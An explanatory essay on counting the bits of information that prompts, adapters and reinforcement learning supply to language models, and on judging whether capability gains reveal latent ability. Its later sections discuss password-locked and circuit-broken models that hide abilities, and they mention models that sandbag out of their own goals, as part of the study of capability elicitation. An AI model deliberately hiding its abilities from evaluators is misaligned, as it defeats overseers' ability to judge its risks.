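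### Selecting by score

Evaluators often try several prompts or settings and keep the one with the best score. Suppose they fix N candidates before looking at any scores, and let J be the number of the winner. The scoring data D can influence the final choice only through J, so

I(final choice; D) ≤ H(J) ≤ log₂ N

H(J) is the average number of bits needed to identify the winner. It reaches log₂ N only if every candidate is equally likely to win. If one of seven candidates wins 90% of the time and the others share the remaining 10% equally, the choice conveys only about 0.7 bits.

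| Choice | Candidates | Most bits the scores can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint per epoch, from the 5th to the 10th | 6 | 2.6 |
| Learning rate, seven values | 7 | 2.8 |
| Learning rate, twelve values | 12 | 3.6 |
| Prompt from a fixed list | 10,000 | 13.3 |

Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's checkpoint by hand from the range in the first row, using 50 development prompts. The second row matches how Morris and colleagues chose the learning rate for the 13-parameter update. They tried seven learning rates and kept the best for each update size.

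Whether to add these bits depends on what the message already contains. If the sender transmits an adapter's weights in full, the weights already reflect the choice of learning rate, so no bits need to be added. If the sender transmits training labels and assumes the receiver knows the training procedure, the message must also specify which of the seven learning rates to use, which adds at most 2.8 bits.

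A choice that takes very few bits to specify can still greatly affect the score. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), LoRA adapters on Gemma-3-1B scored from 0 to about 20.5 depending on which of twelve learning rates the experimenters used. This 3.6-bit choice determined how well the adapter learned from its training data, but didn't supply the ability itself. An evaluator who tried only one rate might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

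Selection also inflates the winning score, because part of that score may be luck. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) warns of this bias in its own learning rates, which it evaluates on the same training runs used to select them. The curves of Vergara-Browne and colleagues probably have a similar bias, since they keep the best results from a sweep. The bound used earlier for small updates shows how large the bias could be. With 1,000 test problems and 95% confidence, the measured accuracy of one prompt fixed in advance exceeds its true accuracy by at most about 4 points. The limit rises to about 5 points for the best of seven candidates and 8 for the best of 10,000. Testing the winner on new problems removes the bias.

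The limit of log₂ N bits applies to one round of selection from a fixed list. If an evaluator runs five rounds, each with 10,000 new prompts based on the previous winner, the scores can supply up to 66 bits. The limit also covers only information from the scores, so if the winning prompt contains a French dictionary, for example, the evaluator has to count the prompt's text as well.

Using the frozen model to generate the candidate prompts can avoid this problem. A sender and receiver who share the model and a random seed can both produce the same 10,000 prompts, so the sender transmits only the index of the best one, which takes 13.3 bits. They also need a short script to generate the list, and scoring each prompt on 100 problems takes a million answers.

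## How much information reinforcement learning supplies

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL) learns from results, like choosing a prompt by its score. It does this many thousands of times, and the candidates are the model's own answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so the only outside information is the problems and the marks.

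### One bit per answer

In reinforcement learning (RL), a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit on average, however long the answer is. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model trains on worked answers, every token carries some information. John Schulman used this contrast to explain why RL works with very small adapters in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). The article estimates that typical training text carries about 1 bit per token, so a worked answer of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 times as much information as a mark.

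It also gives a more exact version for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. Each sampled answer changes the weights by

G = S · A

S is the direction that would make the answer more likely, and A, the advantage, measures how much better the answer scored than expected. Anyone who has the model and the answer can compute S without the answer key. All the information that the update contains about the key therefore comes through A:

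I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

R is the marking rule, and the history is all the training so far. If the advantage A has two possible values, its entropy H(A) is at most 1 bit. GRPO compares each answer with the others for the same problem, so A can take more values. But for eight answers, the eight binary marks determine all eight advantages, so the advantages together still carry at most eight bits.

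Alice and Bob now both have the model, the problems and the random seed, but only Alice has the answer key. Bob can generate the same answers as Alice, so she sends him one mark for each answer, and they both update their models in the same way.

A right-or-wrong mark carries a full bit only if the model is right half the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, a mark carries 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. If the model never solves a problem, every mark on that problem is the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

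In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. Each answer is marked right or wrong, which supplies at most one bit, so the total is at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number, and could hold 6 million bits at the 2 bits per parameter that the lab assumes.

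Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in RL on both MATH and GSM8K. In SFT, low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, which suggests they had run out of capacity. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, reports that a rank-1 adapter on SmolLM3 also matched full fine-tuning's rewards over 500 steps of RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on only 5.3 million answers, so the grades on those answers carried at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte.

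Thinking Machines Lab doesn't claim that all reinforcement learning has this limit. A model also trained to predict what it will observe could learn much more from each attempt.

### Information per unit of computation

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares RL with pretraining. In pretraining, the model has a new token to learn from at every step. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and a model that already predicts text well still gets about 3 bits from each token.

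In RL, the model must write a whole answer before it gets a score. Ord treats 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an early reasoning model's chain of thought, in which case RL supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. A software task that takes a person an hour or two might need a million tokens, which reduces this to less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates the overall loss of efficiency at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. According to a post on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, RL also produces fewer samples per unit of computation, and for most of training each sample carries far less information.

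Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the information available to it. Marks for partial success could carry more than one bit, and a bit about success on the task is usually more useful than a bit about the wording of a web comment.

Counting marks also leaves out the ability that the training computation can produce. Ord mentions DeepMind's Go programs, which used reinforcement learning to reach superhuman play. A network with random weights can't play Go, but the rules fit on a page, so Alice could send Bob the rules and let him repeat the training. Her message would be short even though the ability was not latent in the starting network. A short message containing the trained weights is better evidence of latent ability, because Bob can use it without any training.

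### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris and colleagues tried to make that message as short as possible. Even at rank 1, LoRA trains millions of parameters on a model with 7 or 8 billion, so they designed TinyLoRA, which can train any number from one upwards. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits the matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest r directions, normally two. Each P is a fixed r × r matrix of random numbers, and training changes only the u numbers in v. These numbers work like coordinates in a random subspace, but changing them can only recombine directions in which W already acts strongly.

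Giving every matrix its own v would still require hundreds of numbers. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with seven such matrices in each, so even one number per matrix would mean 560 numbers. Morris and colleagues therefore let groups of matrices share the same v. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 of these matrices, so training 13 numbers works out to one for about every 15 matrices. Bob can compute U, Σ and V from the frozen model and generate the random matrices from a seed, so Alice has to send only the 13 trained numbers, which take up 208 bits at 16 bits each. Zhu and colleagues later used the same design for the updates they compressed to under 8,000 bits.

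Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and, for comparison, with SFT. They give a starting score of 76%.

| Trained parameters | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT uses parameters on irrelevant details. A worked answer contains one writer's wording as well as the reasoning, and the training loss counts every token. In RL, the model keeps writing new answers, so features unrelated to success average out while useful ones add up.

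The RL run marked four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, which produced 90,000 marks. No number of marks can supply more information than the answer key contains, which is about 75,000 bits if each answer takes 10 bits. The 13 numbers stored at most 208 bits of that information.

Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only its style had to change. For example, learning to write longer answers may take few parameters and is known to help with mathematics. In their runs on harder problems, larger updates tended to give both longer answers and higher rewards. The theory also fits the steering vector that worked mainly by making "To" a more likely first word.

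The developers had already post-trained the starting model, so the 208 bits are in addition to whatever information the post-training supplied. The same is true of the short programs for post-trained models.

### The starting score

The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain. The paper's text gives the model's score before training as 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. Its results table gives the same model 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters on a harder set of problems, a gain of 3.6 points.

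The table also gives 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version, so the text may contain a mix-up between the two models. The figures may instead come from different test setups, since the table takes its starting scores from another group's paper. Another passage attributes the GSM8K results to a different model, Qwen3-8B, and gives 94.7% with 13 parameters.

Kulkarni and colleagues, who searched for TinyLoRA updates without gradients, also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training, and their results support the higher starting score. The model scored 90.9% on GSM8K when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, and 91.7% when it always chose the most probable token. Training up to 16 TinyLoRA parameters with GRPO raised the sampling score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

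Both groups also used the same six mathematics tests. Kulkarni and colleagues measured an average of 51.4% for the untrained model when it always chose the most probable token. Morris and colleagues reported averages of 40.3% before training and 50.1% after training 13 parameters. The two groups tested and graded answers differently, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but the test setup seems to affect scores about as much as the training did.

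Even a gain of 3.6 points is too large for 208 bits of memorized answers to explain. But if the model really started at 88.2%, a score of 83% after SFT would mean that training had made it worse, perhaps because the style of the worked answers suited it badly. SFT's low scores would then be weak evidence that it needs more parameters than RL.

### Small updates on other models

Kulkarni and colleagues found larger gains in Qwen2.5-7B before post-training. The table shows its scores before and after GRPO training of 256 TinyLoRA parameters. MATH-500 is a set of 500 test problems from MATH.

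| Test | Model | Random sampling | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 64.9% | 88.0% |
| GSM8K | 256 numbers trained | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| MATH-500 | Untrained | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| MATH-500 | 256 numbers trained | 60.4% | 67.1% |

With random sampling, the trained model still did worse than the untrained model when it always chose the most probable token. Telling Bob to switch from one way of choosing tokens to the other takes one bit. RL mostly made the model produce its good answers more reliably here.

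The search without gradients used even less information than RL. It tried about 500 candidate adapters and received only the number of problems each solved out of 256, which is about 8 bits per candidate. The scores supplied at most about 4,000 bits in total, compared with up to 101,000 for a typical GRPO run. With four trained numbers and random sampling, the search raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by 10.3 points, and GRPO raised it by 6.9. With 64 or 256 numbers, the search usually did worse than GRPO on this test, probably because 500 scores are too few to explore so many dimensions.

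In one of the largest gains, the search raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's GSM8K score by 27.3 points, from 41.5%, by training just two numbers. Part of the gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself at the end of many answers, so a small update may need to change little to produce a large gain.

Most of the impressive results come from Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and that training fewer than five barely improved their performance. When Kulkarni and colleagues used GRPO to train up to four numbers in Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size, scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 rose by at most 1.9 points.

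Qwen models may have learned more mathematics in pretraining, or their design may respond better to small updates. If their pretraining data also included problems like those in GSM8K, a tiny update could bring out remembered solutions. Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its main RL experiments because Qwen's pretraining data makes it harder to tell what a model learned during RL. The Llama results avoid this problem, but a rank-1 adapter takes up 48 million bits at 16 bits per parameter, which makes it much weaker evidence of latent ability than a 208-bit update.

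### What each method stores

Tan and colleagues measured how much information about the training examples SFT and GRPO each leave in an adapter. With each method, they trained the same rank-4 adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three passes through the same 2,000 three-digit addition problems. GRPO sampled eight answers per problem on each pass. The model solved 77% of new problems before this training, 93.5–96% after SFT, and 94% after GRPO.

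Learning to add reduces the codelength of every correct answer, including answers to new problems. Tan and colleagues therefore counted only how much more the codelength fell on the training problems than on 2,000 new ones, which was 215 bits for SFT and 113 for GRPO. Some of this difference could arise if the training problems happened to be easier, so they also trained control adapters on a third set of problems and made the same comparison, which gave 22 bits for SFT and 55 for GRPO. Subtracting these leaves about 193 bits of stored information for SFT and 57 for GRPO.

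The three-to-one ratio is rough, because each figure averages only three runs and the SFT control varied by 36 bits between runs. Both amounts are far smaller than the millions of bits an adapter of this size can probably store.

A second experiment used facts that the model could not have known. The main task was to read a field from a made-up personnel record in the prompt, but some training questions were about secrets that appeared only in the training answers. For example, the code for user80400 was 49. SFT stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits in the eight-digit ones. GRPO stored no bits from either, although both methods reached 100% on the main task.

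In the addition task, GRPO stored some training answers, even though nobody showed them to the model. The limit of one bit per mark doesn't prevent this, because the model writes the answer itself. If the model gives the correct sum a probability of one half, picking out that answer takes one bit, which a mark can supply, and training then makes all its digits more likely. If the probability is one in a thousand, the model has to write a thousand answers on average before a mark can confirm a correct one.

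The eight-digit secrets fit this explanation because the model never produced the right number, but the two-digit secrets fit it less well. For a secret that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model wrote 1,536 answers, of which up to ten were correct. A single correct guess reveals all 6.6 bits of the secret. Yet ten correct guesses shortened the secret's codelength by only 0.48 bits, so GRPO used very little of the information in the marks.

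RL can't teach a model a fact it would almost never guess, so a small RL update is better evidence of latent ability than an equally small update from an unknown source. A small update could contain the 128-bit key to a company's messages, but RL could not have put it there. A model guessing at the key would practically never decrypt a message correctly, so it would earn no rewards. A dangerous ability that appears after a short RL run is therefore unlikely to depend on a fact of this kind that the model lacked before the run.

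For the same reason, a failed RL run is weak evidence that an ability is absent. A model that, like Gemma, usually answers English questions in English might never answer in Greek during training and so never be rewarded for it, even if it could do so well.

### Whether RL adds reasoning ability

If RL can reward only what a model already produces, it may not add any reasoning ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by letting models try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right.

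The RL-trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version. In another experiment, RL raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

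Lucky guesses could inflate these scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The starting model had solved 25 hard GSM8K problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. They also found that the starting model assigned high probability to a sample of the RL-trained model's answers, so encoding those answers with the starting model would take few bits per token.

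By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked answers did better than its starting model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can add new reasoning patterns. This fits Tan and colleagues' result, because worked answers can contain things that the model being trained would never have written on its own.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the view that RL mostly selects among existing behaviours. It reports that an adapter trained to imitate an RL-trained model on 100 problems matched that model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, for all four pairs of models tested. The adapters had 0.27–0.49% as many parameters as the models, which is still millions, so the small number of problems is stronger evidence for this view than the small size of the adapters.

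Yue and colleagues' conclusion depends on how many attempts count as reasonable. They acknowledge that even random tokens would form a solution given an astronomically large number of attempts.

This matters most for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. RL has then made the model able to do the task in practice, even though it could already do every step.

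Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the RL methods of the time and suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might add new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can extend reasoning beyond the starting model if it uses a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones.

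The information argument suggests that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. After training on easier problems, however, it may occasionally solve the hard one and begin to earn rewards. Many such stages could build an ability that the starting model would almost never have shown, as in Go, with little information from outside. A 208-bit update is more likely to have strengthened something the model could already do.

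## Whether bits or parameter count should decide what counts as latent

A 208-bit update has little room for new ability, which suggests a general rule: a gain shows latent ability when the intervention supplied far fewer bits than the ability itself would take to specify. To make this precise, let b be the length of the shortest message anyone has found that raises a frozen model to score s on task T. Let C(T, s) be the task's complexity without the model, which is the length of the shortest self-contained program that reaches the same score. The intervention then supplied a share of

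b / C(T, s)

If the share is close to zero, the ability was latent. If it is close to one, the intervention could hold enough information to specify the ability from scratch, so the gain is not evidence that the model already had it.

### The case for counting bits

Bits can measure prompts, training data and adapters on one scale, whereas the trainable parameter count is zero for every prompt. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, those parameters take up 160 to 1,600 bits, the same range as a short prompt.

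Parameter counts also depend on how someone writes an update down. A rank-1 LoRA update to one of GPT-3's large matrices has 24,576 numbers. Multiplying its two thin matrices together gives the same update as a full matrix of 151 million numbers, about 6,000 times as many. The model behaves identically with either form, and a receiver can compute the full matrix from the two thin ones, so both forms carry the same information.

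Bit counts have this advantage only if the evaluator looks for a short encoding. An evaluator who simply stores the full matrix at 16 bits per number will count 2.4 billion bits, which is just the parameter count multiplied by 16, although 393,000 bits would be enough.

### Four test cases

A cipher that replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet can be explained in one sentence, so a model that had never learned it would need very few bits. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports a similar case from an experiment with five-digit strings. One operation, F, moves the first digit to the end, and another, G, adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Copies of three small language models trained only on F never got G right, while copies trained on both were almost always right. The models could probably already add three to a digit, so part of what they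 learned may have been which operation the instruction meant.

G fits in 27 characters of Python, or 216 bits. A prompt explaining it might have a dozen tokens and take about 40 bits. Calling everything under 1,000 bits latent would therefore misclassify G. The rule does better, because 40 bits is about a fifth of 216, which isn't "far fewer". But with programs this short, using a different programming language could change that fraction severalfold, so the rule isn't a reliable way to tell where very simple abilities came from.

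Suppose a developer hides a model's programming ability behind a random 128-bit password, and nothing else unlocks it. The ability is latent, yet unlocking it takes three times as many bits as explaining G. No single cut-off in bits can classify both cases correctly, but the rule can, because a program that writes software without a language model would presumably take many millions of bits.

The rule has trouble with another string of 128 random bits, an encryption key. A model may know a standard cipher but lack the key to a company's messages. If a self-contained program for the cipher takes 8,000 bits, the key is only 1.6% of the total, so the rule counts the ability to read the messages as latent, even though the model could not have read any of them without the key. A low share shows that most of the information was in the model, but the ability may still depend on the small part that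 was missing. One way to distinguish the key from the password is to try each without the model. The key still works in any program for the same cipher, while the password is useless without the locked model.

The third case is 10,000 new facts at 20 random bits each. The intervention has to supply all 200,000 bits, whatever the model knows about language, and a self-contained program would need them too. The share is therefore close to one, and the rule correctly counts the facts as taught. A parameter count could easily mislead here. A rank-1 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model trains only about 0.04% of the parameters, but at 2 bits per trained parameter it could store 5 million bits, 25 times as many as the facts require.

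Finally, suppose a user writes out a company's procedure for calculating a check digit, and the model follows it. The prompt has 300 tokens and takes about 900 bits to encode, and a Python version of the procedure takes about 800. The user supplied the algorithm that the model carried out, much as a user supplies the vocabulary by pasting in a French–English dictionary.

However, the result changes if the account numbers appear within the text of customers' emails. A self-contained program would then have to understand English, so C(T, s) would be enormous and the share would fall almost to zero, even though the user still wrote out the whole algorithm. To find out where the algorithm came from, the evaluator has to present the task in a form that requires little besides the algorithm.

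| Ability | Trainable parameters | Bits supplied | Bits without the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit rule explained in a prompt | 0 | about 40 | at most 216 | Intervention |
| Programming behind a password | 0 | 128 | unknown, presumably millions | Model |
| 10,000 new facts in a rank-1 adapter | 2.5 million | at least 200,000 | at least 200,000 | Intervention |
| Check-digit procedure in a prompt | 0 | about 900 | about 800 | Intervention |

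### Estimating complexity without the model

The rule depends on C(T, s), which nobody can compute and which Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not measure. Any program an evaluator finds gives only an upper limit on it. Finding a short program can therefore refute a claim that an ability is latent, but failing to find one is only weak evidence for the claim.

Random content is an exception, because counting gives a lower limit on the bits needed to specify it. There are 2^200,000 possible sets of 10,000 facts with 20 random bits each, and fewer than 2^199,990 messages shorter than 199,990 bits. The chance that any of those messages specifies the right set is therefore less than 1 in 1,024. If a 1,000-bit update made a model recite the facts, they must already have been in the model. As with the bound on overfitting, the evaluator has to fix the coding scheme before anyone draws the facts.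 A developer could test evaluators by planting random facts in a model's pretraining data and asking the evaluators to find out whether the model has those facts.

For ordinary abilities, the most usable substitute is a control model that lacks the ability. The evaluator applies the same methods to both models and compares

bits the model needs to reach score s / bits the control needs to reach score s

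As with matched budgets, the best control can read English but was not trained on the subject. In the check-digit example, a control that can read emails but was not trained on the procedure needs the same 900 bits, so the ratio is about one and the evaluator correctly concludes that the user supplied the procedure.

The choice of control determines which ability is tested. With the encrypted messages, a control that has never seen the cipher tests for knowledge of both the cipher and the key, while one that knows the cipher tests only for knowledge of the key. The ratio is also only an estimate, since someone may find a better method for either model.

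### Models with a known hidden ability

The best test of any such measure is a model in which the experimenters themselves hid an ability. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues used such models in *The Elicitation Game* to compare ways of recovering the ability. They password-locked some models in the ordinary way and locked others with a new method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations on chosen inputs. The circuit-broken models were harder to unlock.

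On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but activation steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques generally helped. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when evaluators have the access to do it.

All of these models had the ability, so each failure was due to the method. Prompting worked where steering failed, even though a steering vector usually takes up far more bits than a prompt, so the size of the intervention doesn't explain the failures. An evaluator who tried only steering could have used tens of thousands of bits, seen no gain and wrongly concluded that the ability was absent.

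Earlier experiments on password-locked models show that the amount of data needed to unlock a model also depends on how it was locked. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of digits. They locked some models only after the models had learned the task, and trained others with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, although both groups had the same hidden ability.

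Training could also usually recover the hidden abilities of their larger models without the password. When they gave each subject area its own password, fine-tuning on one area often unlocked the others too. Reinforcement learning, which needs no worked answers, recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse on competition mathematics. Without the password, the mathematics model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was weak at mathematics, so it produced too few correct answers to reward.

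Nobody appears to have measured how many bits it takes to unlock a password-locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues count demonstrations rather than bits. Donoway and colleagues list tests of excess description length on ordinary models and on models that had already learned a related skill, but none on password-locked models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk by one of the researchers, reports that eight worked examples restored most of the locked performance on mathematics. If each example is 200 tokens long and each token carries 3 bits, the eight examples carry roughly 4,800 bits.

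The experiment would require fairly few resources. The locked model and the weak model it imitates have similar scores before training, so an evaluator could train both on the same demonstrations and compare their excess description lengths. If the measure works, the locked model's should be far lower. The weak model is smaller and generally learns less well, so a second control the same size as the locked model would help.

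Even a clear success with password-locked models might not carry over to models that hide an ability for other reasons. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they have developed or reasoning in the context.

### Reweighting and reach

Li and Liu would instead ask whether a gain extends what the model can practically reach or only makes reachable behaviour more frequent. They explain the difference with a formula borrowed from physics, where a system settles into a balance between low energy and high entropy. In their version, training looks for new answer probabilities q that minimize a free energy:

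average energy under q + β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ stands for the frozen model's probabilities, and the energy of an answer is low if the training signal favours it. The KL term penalizes moving away from the frozen model, and β sets the size of the penalty. For reinforcement learning, the energy is minus the reward R, and the solution is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. It can't help an answer whose old probability was zero.

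Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the frozen model is right once in 1,024 attempts. The factor for a correct answer contributes 1.44/β bits, and a correct answer needs about 10 bits to become as likely as a wrong one.

| β | Bits added to a correct answer | Chance of a correct answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 14.4 | 96% |

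With a modest change in β, the model goes from almost always wrong to almost always right, even though training only reweights answers it could already give. Li and Liu therefore warn against treating a sudden jump in a benchmark score as evidence of a new capability.

Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula. The energy of an answer is −β log(p_demo/p₀), where p_demo is its probability among the demonstrations. If the demonstrations contain an answer that the frozen model could never give, p₀ is zero and the energy is undefined. In practice, language models give almost every sequence a tiny probability, so Li and Liu use practical reach instead.

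They distinguish four situations. The model may already produce the behaviour reliably. It may produce it only rarely, in which case repeated sampling reveals it. It may need search, tools or feedback along the way to get through a long series of unlikely steps. Or it may be unable to produce the behaviour at all without new information.

This account and the bits rule conflict in the case of the 128-bit password. The programming ability is latent under the bits rule, but under Li and Liu's criterion it is within reach only for someone who knows the password. They accept this kind of dependence and say that any claim about reach is relative to the model, the sampling method, the scoring signal and the computing budget. Reach matters more to an evaluator worried about misuse, because a latent ability that nobody can unlock does no harm. Bits are better for finding out whether pretraining or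 the intervention supplied the ability.

Qu's experiments add a case between elicited and taught, in which a model already has the component skills and a little teaching helps it combine them. After learning F and G separately, the copies carried out either operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then failed completely on two of the three models. But when Qu first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 100 worked combinations, its score rose to 6.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 45.2%. With 300 worked combinations, it scored 75.1% before reinforcement learning and 98.8% after.

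The third model, Gemma-3-1B, shows how uncertain a measurement of reach can be. It too had solved none of the 150 test problems, but reinforcement learning raised its score to 47.6%. Qu found in the logs that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before training began. Tests of the separate parts can also mislead. Some copies that had seen G only inside combinations failed almost every direct test of G, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that testing the parts hasn't yet been shown to predict the results of training better than testing complete solutions.

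Other recent results on reach vary by task. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models much better at recalling facts in a few attempts, but that their advantage over the untrained models shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. This suggests that most of the facts were already in the untrained models. By contrast, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents, which act over many steps, kept their advantage as the number of attempts rose, under three training algorithms. This fits Li and Liu's third situation, in which the obstacle is a long series of steps.

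The training signal also affects how much information an intervention supplies. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to produce a particular film quotation. Rewarding the model for getting closer, instead of only for an exact match, radically changed how it learned. The number of bits in each reward helps explain why. For a 50-character quotation, the number of edits still needed has about 51 likely values, so each score can carry up to 5.7 bits about the target. An exact-match reward carries almost no information until the model succeeds, while a reward for getting closer lets the experimenter supply the quotation a little at a time.

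### Customizing a model and adding knowledge

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, challenge a related division, the common belief among developers that fine-tuning is good for customizing a model's style and bad for adding knowledge. They call this a distinction without a difference. They point out that small steps lead from style to a fact about the world: from writing in British English, to writing as a British person, to writing as an athlete who plays for England, to writing as though England had won the World Cup.

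They began with two experiments on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. In one, they fine-tuned copies to write in ten different tones, such as formal or sarcastic, and another model matched the answers to the tones with 96.3% accuracy. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended, and it then answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

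The two experiments differed in several ways. Zhao and colleagues estimated that a tone carries about 5 bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts. The articles also contained many numbers and took a different form from the test questions. To separate these influences, Zhao and colleagues ran about 4,000 further experiments. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the training data and the number of passes in proportion. Facts about a character the model was meant to play were not significantly easier to learn than facts about real things.

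These results support measuring how much information an intervention supplies instead of sorting interventions into two kinds. They don't show that elicited and taught abilities are the same, because the invented facts were new to the model whether they concerned a character or an animal. By contrast, the model could already produce various tones, and 5 bits is enough to choose one.

Bits alone also don't predict how well fine-tuning will work. With similar amounts of text per fact, training on questions and answers gave better results than training on articles, even when the test was to complete an article. Models also struggled to reason with their new facts, including facts they could state when asked directly. If a model learns little from 200,000 bits of facts, the problem may be the way the data presents them.

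### Latency as a matter of degree

The remaining alternative is to report how the score rises with the number of bits supplied, without defining "latent" or deciding whether an ability qualifies. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do this, and Qu similarly treats the thresholds between categories as choices to report. Suppose two models both reach 65% after an intervention of a million bits, but with 500 bits one reaches 60% and the other 15%. This difference is visible in the curves but not in the final scores.

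The curve for the 10,000 new facts would be nearly straight, because each additional fact takes another 20 bits. The curve for a locked ability would stay flat until the message was long enough to unlock it, then jump. An early jump followed by a slow rise would suggest that part of the ability was latent and that the intervention taught the rest.

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs a limit as well as a curve. The limit has to be based on the threat, and it can't be a number of bits alone, because some bits are much harder to get than others. Anyone can paste in a million bits from a public textbook, but only a few experts may be able to get a secret procedure of 5,000 bits.

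Bits should therefore replace parameter count as the measure of what an intervention supplied. But we should not call an ability latent without comparing that number of bits with the number needed to teach the ability to a model that lacks it.

### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator can make that comparison possible by reporting five things. The following entries are for an invented chemistry test.

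| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scores against bits | 30% with no intervention, 52% at 400 bits (prompt), 66% at 6,000 bits (adapter), 71% at 2 million bits (training examples) |
| Precision | Adapter: 1,496 numbers at 4 bits each and one 16-bit scale. Text: coded with the frozen model's probabilities |
| Held free | Frozen weights, Python and its general libraries, training code, a random seed fixed in advance |
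| Selection | Best of 200 prompts (7.6 bits) and 12 learning rates (3.6 bits), with final scores on 1,000 new questions |
| Control | Same design, pretrained without chemistry: 27% with no intervention, 28% at 400 bits, 35% at 6,000 bits, 58% at 2 million bits |

The scores should include those of methods that failed, since *The Elicitation Game* shows that one method can miss a capability that another finds. Repeating each run with different data and random seeds would show how much of any difference in scores is due to chance.

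Converting a parameter count into bits requires knowing the precision of each parameter. The same 1,496 parameters would take about 24,000 bits at 16 bits each, which would make the adapter look four times as informative.

The list of what the bit count excludes matters because anything on it could contain the ability. A reader should be able to check that no library includes a chemistry database and that the evaluator didn't write the training code around the test questions. If the count also excluded the training questions, the 2 million bits would cover only the answers.

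The selection entry covers both the few bits that choosing among candidates can add and the luck that can inflate the winning score. It should count every candidate the evaluator tried, including those from abandoned runs.

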